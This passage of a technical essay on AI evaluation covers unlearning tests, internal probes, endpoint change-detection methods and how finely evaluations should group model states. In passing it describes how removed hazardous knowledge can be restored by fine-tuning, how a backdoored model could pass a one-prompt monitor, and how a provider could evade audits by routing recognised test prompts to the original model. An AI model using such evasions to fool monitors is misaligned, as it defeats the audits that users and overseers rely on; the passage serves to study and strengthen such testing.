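| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | None | Not reached | Not applicable |

The five rows have practically the same accuracy on the forgotten class, but further training separates them. SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any retrained network and kept more of their other abilities, which is good evidence that traces of the class had survived. SCRUB recovered fastest but got everything else wrong, so its fast recovery may only mean that it had started to give the same answer to every image.

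The similarity index predicts these outcomes poorly. Amnesiac's representation was by far the least similar to the retrained model's, yet Amnesiac never recovered in the training it received. A representation can differ from a retrained one because it retains the old knowledge or because the method has scrambled it, and the index cannot distinguish the two. Each method was also run only three times.

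Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried a different internal measurement on language models. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, they calculated

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

$L(x)$ is the model's error in predicting text $x$, so $F_i$ is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the predictions. The researchers measured how much unlearning had shifted these sensitivities on text about the target subject, text about related subjects that the model should still know, and general text.

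Ataee and Triantafillou applied twelve methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. One method, DPO, lowered accuracy by 9.3% on the target and 6.6% on related subjects, which looks like a mild and slightly selective effect. But it shifted the sensitivities, the internal measure, by 7.6% for the target and 17.8% for related subjects. Across the twelve methods, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity were almost unrelated. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a shift shows only that something changed, not necessarily that the knowledge is gone.

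They then gave eleven of the resulting models the same small amount of further training on the forgotten subjects. The model unlearned with a method called RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Three models that unlearning had barely changed gained less than one point, because they had lost nothing. Three that unlearning had ruined gained at most 1.2 points. The rank correlation between the sensitivity shift on the target subject and the accuracy regained was 0.65 ($p = 0.030$).

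This correlation is weaker support for the internal measurement than it seems. Some of the ruined models had lost 55.1% of their accuracy on the target and were down to chance (25% on four-option questions), so the original model must have scored about 56%. On that basis, RMU had lost about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU about 30, so both regained almost everything. An evaluator could have predicted the size of their recovery from the drop in their test scores, but could only have learned from the further training that the loss was reversible.

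### Applying the same change to both models

Each of these experiments compares models twice, first as they are and then after the same change. The change acts as an additional test. Let $U$ be a set of changes, such as a round of fine-tuning or a small disturbance of the weights, and let $R_T$ again be the record on a suite $T$. Two models are equivalent under this stricter test if

$$R_T(u(M)) = R_T(u(M')) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

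If $U$ includes the option of changing nothing, the new equivalence classes are at least as fine as the old ones. The idea resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem, except that the continuations include training.

Requiring models to behave alike under disturbance also limits how they can be organised internally. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that simple two-layer networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, and dissimilar functions with similar representations. Networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom and need representations suited to the task.

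The second comparison needs its own controls. Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed, so the evaluator has to know how much variation to expect. Yong and colleagues used ten retrained networks for this, and three never recovered the class. The evaluator also has to test the models' other abilities, because otherwise a broadly damaged model will seem to resist relearning.

Testing any finite set of changes leaves others untested. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited input-output testing can't certify how a model will behave after its next update, though they deliberately built their example models.

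Applying the same change to every model can also remove differences between them. Some models have seen more material resembling a benchmark during training than others, so they may score higher on it even if they are otherwise weaker. To correct for this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned every model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it on the rest. They did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

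Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average tau across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest component of variation in the scores, which tracks how much computation went into a model's original training, grew from 70% to 86% of the total.

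These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from differences in preparation. The effect may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in many of the models. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, and much larger models might behave differently.

A company that will use a model without modifying it needs the ordinary score, since better preparation is a real advantage to its users. If the company will fine-tune the model on its own data, it should prefer the ranking after fine-tuning.

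### Whether internal differences matter

Someone who judges systems purely by what they do can accept all of these findings. On this view, an internal difference that has no effect on behaviour under any circumstances is immaterial, because it gives users no reason to prefer one model over the other. The clearest example is a pair of models that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines software that searches a language model for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. When the inputs varied in controlled ways, the software returned circuits with different structures, and each seemed to have its own speciality. But the circuits were interchangeable in function, so an evaluator who treated each one as a separate mechanism would have counted one mechanism as several.

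Internal measurements can also exaggerate tiny differences. In one of the four-unit networks that He and colleagues studied, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowers $\varphi$ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. Around the point where this happens, changing the reliability by one ten-thousandth alters the full causal structure that the theory describes by only 0.02%. $\varphi$ is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, so its value can jump when a different cut becomes the one with the smallest loss per connection.

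Much of the dispute depends on what "any circumstances" includes. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers and will never alter it. If suppressed knowledge never reappears in the model's answers, users have no reason to care whether it is still in the weights. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, which might restore the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that even quantization, a routine processing step, can restore knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. The unlearning results therefore don't refute the behavioural view, because the models do behave differently, though only after a change that the original test left out.

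This is also the best argument for measuring a model's internals. If an internal measurement predicts what a model will do after a later change, an evaluator can learn about the difference before the change happens. There is still little evidence for such predictions. Weight changes in the skull networks revealed a clear difference, but those networks are far simpler than a language model. Neither of the two internal measurements of unlearning predicted recovery well on its own. For now, making the change to a copy of the model and observing the result is more reliable.

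An internal difference can matter for reasons other than future behaviour. If a person has a right to have their data deleted, the obligation may be to remove the data's influence on the model, regardless of what the model outputs. Yoon and colleagues use retraining as the standard for this reason.

Consciousness is the hardest example. Integrated information theory identifies it with $\varphi$, so the recurrent network and the chain would differ in consciousness even though they pass the same behavioural test. Critics of such theories use the unfolding argument, which is that any recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behaviour, so no behavioural experiment can support a claim that only one of them is conscious.

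He and colleagues reply that the argument applies only to behaviour, since recording from inside the networks soon distinguishes them. They are right, but the recording shows only which network is integrated. To show that integration produces experience, researchers would need an independent sign of experience, and the usual signs, such as what a subject reports, are also behaviour. On the behavioural view, the difference is therefore untestable and so not worth deciding, while on the other view, a difference between feeling something and feeling nothing would matter even if nobody could test for it.

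### What an internal probe can miss

Inspecting a model's internals has limits much like those of testing its outputs. A probe is a tool that measures some internal feature of a network. Its limits resemble those of Mahran's judges, who could prove only that a model draws certain distinctions. A reliable probe that gives different readings for two states shows that they differ, but states with the same reading may still differ in something the probe does not measure.

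He and colleagues calculated that if an experimenter records three units of a four-unit network and never the fourth, networks with a $\varphi$ of anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits can produce exactly the same recordings. The largest possible value for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so the recordings leave almost the whole range open, and more trials don't narrow it. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, two mechanisms gave identical recordings however long the recording ran, but setting one hidden unit once distinguished them.

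*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues that different internal mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention if the interventions act only on observable variables.

The result of an intervention test also depends on where in the network the experimenter intervenes. Lžičař built small language-model-style networks from known programs, so how they worked was already known. At four intermediate steps, the correct pair of internal directions predicted the effect of an intervention almost perfectly, and none of 500 random pairs did as well. At the final step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct pair, so testing only that step could not have identified the correct account.

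Yong and colleagues report an inconsistency if a network's representation lies outside the range of the retrained networks. If it lies inside, they report only "no signature", which does not prove that the network has forgotten.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) studied classifiers that had learned to tell land birds from water birds partly by the background. In the hardest group of images, such as water birds on land, the original classifier was right only 11.8% of the time. One repair method raised this to 81.3%. Yet a probe could read the background from the repaired networks' representations about 85% of the time, almost exactly as often as before the repair.

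To test whether the networks could still use this information, Lu and Ji strengthened its trace in the representation and passed the result to each network's own final layer. Some networks went back to classifying birds by their backgrounds, while others were much less affected. So a trace that a probe can detect may be harmless, and an intervention is needed to check whether it is.

Showing that something is present also takes much less work than showing that nothing else is. He and colleagues wanted to certify which attention heads carry an answer in models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They needed to find only one working set to certify that a small set of heads is enough, which took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. To certify that no pair of heads is enough, they had to rule out all 56,280 to 165,600 pairs in a model, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions for a single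 task in a single model.

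## Tests designed to detect small changes in a model

Most users reach a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider serves the model, and see only its outputs. They can check whether the model has changed by sending any prompt and comparing the outputs with earlier ones. They don't need to know which answers are correct.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. An auditor chooses some prompts and collects outputs from a reference, such as the published weights or the same endpoint last month, and from the endpoint today. Let $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the reference and the endpoint give output $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis to test is

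$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every output } y \text{ and every chosen prompt } x.$$

This is equivalence under a suite, with complete outputs in place of marks.

### Comparing whole outputs

To compare outputs, the auditor needs a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both texts have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy,

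$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are outputs from the reference, and $z$ and $z'$ are outputs from the endpoint. If the two distributions are the same, outputs from different sources are as similar as outputs from the same source, and the result is zero.

Suppose one model writes "cat" with probability 0.66 and another does so with probability 0.95, and both write "ball" otherwise. Two outputs from the first model match 55.1% of the time, two from the second match 90.5% of the time, and one from each match 64.4% of the time. The discrepancy is $0.551 + 0.905 - 2 \times 0.644 \approx 0.168$, even though both models usually write "cat".

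The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. A kernel that records only whether each answer is correct would miss any change that leaves accuracy the same. One that records only whether two texts are identical can detect any difference in principle, but it would need a huge sample because long outputs almost never repeat exactly. Counting the positions where two texts match works better with small samples but misses some differences. For example, if one model always writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another always writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, "yes" is equally common at each position in both, so the discrepancy is zero.

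Gao and colleagues tested for changes in models by having them continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median power (probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

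They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. One, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

This test is less reliable for subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that its detection rate for quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. Running the same model on different serving software could also trigger the test.

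### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the sampled token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect small changes in a model.

1. Send the single letter "x" as the prompt and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the top candidates (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
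2. Repeat this to collect a set of responses from each period, ten in the main experiments. If a token is missing from one response's list, assign it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability over each set. If these averages are $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for token $i$, and $m$ tokens appear in total, calculate
$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$
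4. Mix the two sets together, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate $S$ again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the original.

The averaging is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that benchmark scores vary between reruns. The random splits show how large $S$ would be from this variation alone.

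Log probabilities can reveal a small change with far fewer responses than the chosen tokens alone. Suppose an update lowers the log probability of "cat" from −0.42 to −0.47, which means its probability falls from 65.7% to 62.5%. If the log probability varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, then with ten responses from each period, the change is more than five times its standard error. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,500 responses from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

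The single-letter prompt "x" can reveal an unrelated update because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the model, and the same weights help to produce every output. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. Some variants were fine-tuned on ordinary conversations for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed.

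The researchers summarised each method's performance by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A detection method produces a number, such as $S$, and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of changed models that trigger an alarm against the share of unchanged models that do, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

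| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Comparison of whole outputs (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. At that rate, comparing ten responses with ten others requires 20 hours of data.

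The intervals for the log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. They were also more sensitive to the smallest changes. Log probabilities reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were removed, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for the comparison of whole outputs. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning through small add-on matrices, which changed the weights far less than full fine-tuning did. In one model, a single step moved them about 3,000 times less.

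The algebra result of 0.878 is evidence for keeping item-level records, but it does not mean that an ordinary benchmark score detects small changes almost as well as a test designed to detect them. Chauvin and colleagues asked each question ten times and calculated the change in accuracy for each question separately. They then averaged the sizes of these changes, ignoring their direction, so gains could not cancel losses. For assistants A and B from the earlier example, this measure would be 0.40, even though their benchmark scores are the same.

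Log-probability tracking is cheap enough to run on many endpoints at once. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if $S$ was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule has to be strict because an hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed.

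They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 altered the model itself.

The method also requires providers to return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

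### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity using only the chosen tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. Near ties cause many of the harmless flips on benchmarks, but they are useful here because a tiny change in the model can change which token is chosen.

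The softmax for two tokens shows why. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by $g$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}.$$

If the two tokens are tied, $g = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, so the derivative is $1/(4\tau)$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If the first token is clearly ahead, $1-p$ is roughly $e^{-g/\tau}$, which shrinks much faster than $\tau$, so the derivative falls to zero.

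Suppose a small change to the weights increases $g$ by 0.01. The table shows how much the first token's probability rises, in percentage points.

| Temperature | Tie ($g$ from 0 to 0.01) | Clear winner ($g$ from 1 to 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | Practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 50.0 | Practically 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the two prompts are about equally informative about a small change in the model. At 0.001, the change moves the tied prompt's output from an even split between tokens to the same token nearly every time, while the other prompt gives the same token before and after the change.

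The auditor also has to consider sampling noise. One sampled token has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so for a small shift $\delta$ in the gap, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\bigl(\delta\,p(1-p)/\tau\bigr)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

For a tie, this ratio equals $\delta^2/(4\tau^2)$, so dividing the temperature by ten makes a small shift detectable with about a hundredth of the samples. For a clear winner, the ratio goes to zero as the temperature does. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and almost every direction of weight change.

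Exact ties between logits should almost never happen if logits can take any value. The researchers attribute the ties they found to rounding, which can make two close logits equal, and to small variations between identical requests, which can change which of two nearly equal logits is higher. A border input therefore gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, and the auditor can find one by trying many one-token prompts three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three attempts have a 75% chance of producing both.

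Once the auditor has found five border inputs, they send each one to the model 50 times to estimate how often each token appears. In each later check, they send each input three times and compare the frequencies. A single input would be unreliable, because when two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. This would happen on all five inputs in only about one in a thousand checks, so if every input gives just one token, the model has very probably changed.

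In tests on variants of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that used only output text cost $67 and reached 0.88. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier table because the variants were different, and because $2.20 pays for all 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log probabilities pays for one.

On live services, the researchers found at least one border input for 73% of 131 endpoints after trying up to 1,000 prompts. The share rose to 78% when they used 2,000 prompts and included endpoints that show some reasoning before they answer. They left out expensive endpoints, so the share could differ for the most advanced models. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

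Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes. The company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

### Whether a detected change matters

These tests check for any difference in outputs, so they often distinguish between states that users would consider the same. At one endpoint in the log-probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers think the provider made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

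*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and accumulates evidence of change over successive rounds. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm didn't show customers whether the answers had got worse.

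Configuration changes can set off similar alarms. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The test asks a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compares how often it picks each option. With 250 requests, costing at most five cents for the four models priced, it clearly separated nearly all pairs among 16 recent models. But it also raised an alarm in at least 99% of tests when DeepSeek Flash stayed the same and only a system prompt asking for direct or lowercase answers was added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes such as a neutral system prompt, which triggered alarms in at most 31% of tests.

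The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared six outside providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash with DeepSeek's own service. They sent each of 12 prompts 50 times, asking the model to choose a digit, and measured how far each provider's choices diverged from the official ones. All six differed significantly. The researchers also gave each service 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use the command line.

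| Provider | Divergence from official service | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 48 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 46 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 53 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 45 |

Aliyun diverged most but passed almost as many tasks as the official service, while DigitalOcean diverged much less and passed the fewest. A second measure, based on long outputs, did show unusually large deviations at DigitalOcean. But 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, which slow servers alone could explain.

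On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%. If two services disagreed on 20% of the questions, a benchmark of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more. The services' outputs certainly differed, but the evidence isn't enough to determine whether they differed in their ability to answer science questions.

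An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Auditors can sometimes recognise which model has replaced the original by comparing its outputs with stored samples from known models. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, ten answers to each of five prompts were enough to pick the right substitute from 15 candidates 99.9% of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied a similar idea to 165 models, using about 120 one-token requests per check. At the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each occurred 10.6% of the time. Auditors can't use this kind of comparison to determine whether an unfamiliar pattern comes from quantization, new software or a different system prompt.

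### Changes these tests miss

Like any fixed suite, these tests can miss changes that appear only on other inputs or later in an answer. For example, Chauvin and colleagues describe a provider that saves money at busy times by making the model end its answers sooner, which can leave the first token unchanged. A model trained to misbehave after a secret phrase might also seem normal when given "x", at least if the auditor has no sample from before that training to compare.

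Faults that depend on the conversation or affect few requests are also hard to catch. For example, a one-token prompt in a new session could not have triggered the Claude Code bug that erased old reasoning. When Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, ten test requests would have had only an 8% chance of including an affected one.

Providers could also hide a change deliberately. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider who recognises the test prompts can send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the prompts secret only delays this, since the provider sees every prompt when it arrives.

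### Using an alarm to start a fuller evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues recommend that auditors use log-probability tracking as a first check to decide when to investigate further. Its main advantage is low cost. An earlier project they mention ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In their own monitoring, suspected changes occurred about 0.86 times per endpoint per year. If a full evaluation costs $100, running it weekly on one endpoint costs $5,200 a year, while running it only after suspected changes would, at that rate, cost about $86, plus a few cents for the monitoring.

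This works only if the auditor has already run the full suite on the old version and kept the item-level results, because that version may no longer be available after a change. When an alarm occurs, the auditor can first repeat the monitoring test to see whether the change persists, and check whether the provider has announced an update. They can then rerun the suite, compare the results item by item, and look for flips that cluster in a subject they care about. If the change is confirmed, they need a new baseline for the monitor and perhaps new border inputs, since the old ties may have disappeared.

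Leshin and colleagues note that a silent change can invalidate earlier safety tests. A hospital that approved an assistant in March and gets an alarm in June knows that its March results may no longer apply and can repeat the dose questions before nurses rely on more answers. It should also repeat them on a regular schedule even without an alarm, because a change that affects only medical questions may not alter the model's response to the letter "x".

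## How to choose the level of detail for an evaluation

A monitoring test can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is material. The first step in choosing an evaluation's level of detail is therefore to identify the decision it will inform.

Suppose a hospital has two options: nurses can use an assistant on its own, or a pharmacist can check every dose it recommends. The assistant can be in a vast number of states, but the hospital only needs to know whether the checks are worth their cost. A grouping of states is fine enough if all the states in each group call for the same action. If $\phi(s)$ is the group that contains state $s$, and $a^*(s)$ is the best action in that state, the condition is

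$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; a^*(s) = a^*(s').$$

A grouping is too fine if it separates states that would lead to the same decision. If the decision has only two options, the coarsest adequate grouping has at most two groups, whether or not some levels of description are privileged. The evaluator may still need many questions to find out which group the assistant is in.

### What a grouping has to preserve

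Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn which actions bring the most reward. Its standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Real problems often have too many states to handle, so researchers group states together, a technique called state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies earlier methods by what each one preserves.

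An abstraction that preserves the full dynamics groups two states together only if each action has the same reward in both states and the same probability of leading to each group. Other abstractions preserve only the value of each action, which is the total reward expected if all later choices are optimal. Others keep only the best action and its value, or only the best action.

In this invented example, the hospital might have any of five versions of an assistant. The values are expected benefits in thousands of dollars.

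| Version | Supplier updates it | Value without checks | Value with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every month | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Every year | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | Every year | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | Every year | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | Every year | 3 | 6 |

Each abstraction in the next table keeps fewer distinctions than the one above it.

| What the grouping preserves | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full dynamics | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 5 |
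| Value of every action | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 4 |
| Best action and its value | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} | 3 |
| Best action only | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} | 2 |

Two groups are enough if the hospital already has one of these versions and only has to decide about the checks, but not if it also has to choose which version to buy. Suppose version 1 costs $1,000 more than version 4. Version 1 is still the better purchase, because its net benefit is $9,000, compared with $8,000 for version 4. But if an evaluation reported only "no checks needed" for both, the hospital would buy the cheaper one.

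Walsh, Li and Littman state in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with an abstraction that preserves the best action and its value always leads to an optimal policy, but planning with one that preserves only the best action may not. Their example is a small grid world whose states have four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both positions and the colour. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, and changing it is never the best action, so an abstraction that preserves the best action and its value can leave the colour out. Preserving only the best action requires just the horizontal position, but a program that plans with this one variable chooses a worse policy.

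In the grid world, extra detail is useful when a program has to learn the values by trial and error. If the program keeps only the best action and its value, its estimates may not settle unless it explores in a fixed way. An evaluator who is still learning how useful each option is should therefore record results for all the options, including those that currently look worse.

### Approximate groups and limited data

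Real model states rarely have exactly equal values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstraction achieves nothing where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate grouping instead.

A short calculation shows what approximation can cost in a single decision. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose that for every action, the values in two states differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If someone takes the best action for $s$ when the system is really in $s'$, then

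$$Q(s', a^*(s)) \;\geq\; Q(s, a^*(s)) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; Q(s, a^*(s')) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; Q(s', a^*(s')) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference between the states, and the middle step holds because $a^*(s)$ is the best action in $s$. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. If the hospital groups only versions whose values are within $500 of each other, treating one version as another can cost it at most $1,000.

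The amount of data also limits how fine the groups can usefully be. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, treats the choice of abstraction as a statistical testing problem, because a program with little data may do better with a coarser description. The same trade-off affects benchmarks. Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 2,000 questions correctly. With five subject groups of 400 questions, each subject's score has a standard error of 2 points. With 100 groups of 20 questions, the standard error is almost 9 points, so most of the apparent differences between subjects would be noise.

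### When another test is worth running

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing individual tests. Tycho is a system for playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, but every move counts against the score, including moves made only to learn something. Tycho's language model can write a program that simulates the game and use it to plan.

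Lehmann and colleagues call two hypotheses about a game benchmark-equivalent if, for every way of playing, both imply the same available actions, outcomes, completed levels and move counts. A player has no reason to find out which of two equivalent hypotheses is true. An exploratory move, or probe, is relevant only if its possible results would lead the player to choose different next steps, and its expected benefit must outweigh its drawbacks.

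One of the games has a status bar that shows roughly how many moves remain. After the first two readings, the initial allowance could be anywhere from 43 to 127 moves. A player who knows a 13-move route to the goal doesn't need to narrow this range, but a player whose only route takes 60 moves does.

The researchers also compared different ways of using the simulator with Claude Opus 4.8. When software automatically requested repairs after each failed prediction, the simulator matched 88.1% of the observed changes it was tested on before the model moved. When the model chose whether to request repairs, the simulator matched 16.2%. Yet the automatic method scored lower, at 83.07 compared with 88.49 for the selective one. Each method had only one run on 25 games, and five of the automatic runs stopped because they reached a limit on calls to the language model. The difference in scores is therefore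 weak evidence that selective repair is better, but it shows that a large gain in accuracy need not improve play.

In one game, the selective method produced a simulator that reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the model had inferred the wrong goal and used 314 moves without completing a level. More tests of how objects moved would not have helped, because the important uncertainty was how to win. The automatic method completed all eight levels of the same game, so more frequent repairs can sometimes help.

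For an ordinary evaluation, the value of a test can be expressed in money. Let $L(a,s)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the model is in state $s$. A test that reveals the state with certainty is worth

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,s)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_a L(a,s)\right].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice without the test, and the second is the expected loss when the choice can depend on the result.

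Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has made the assistant's dose advice worse. Installing a harmful update would cost the hospital $200,000, while postponing any update costs $5,000. Without a test, installing has an expected cost of $20,000, so the hospital should postpone, at a cost of $5,000. With a perfect test, it would postpone only in the 10% of cases where the update is harmful, for an expected cost of $500. The test is therefore worth $4,500.

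If the chance of damage is only 0.4%, the hospital should install the update without a test, at an expected cost of $800. A perfect test would reduce this to $20, saving $780, so it isn't worth running if it costs $1,000. If the hospital will postpone the update anyway because its staff have no time to install it, even a perfect test is worth nothing for this decision.

### Building a suite and checking it with planted variants

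Once the evaluator knows which decision the test should inform, five steps lead to a suite with a known level of detail.

1. *Define the concept.* Write down what the suite should measure and divide it into parts.
2. *List the differences.* For each part, state which changes the suite must catch, how large they have to be, and which changes it should ignore.
3. *Plant variants.* Make copies of the system that contain these changes, some of which should count as different and others as the same.
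4. *Measure the alarms.* Run the suite repeatedly on every copy and on the unchanged system, and record how often it reports a difference.
5. *Report the limits.* Publish the smallest change of each kind that the suite detects with 80% probability, along with its rate of false alarms.

In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) focus on the first step, which they say evaluators often skip. They express a broad concept as sentence templates with slots. For hate-based rhetoric, one template describes text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression towards it. One slot lists kinds of groups, and the other lists expressions such as slurs, negative stereotypes and comparisons with animals or disease.

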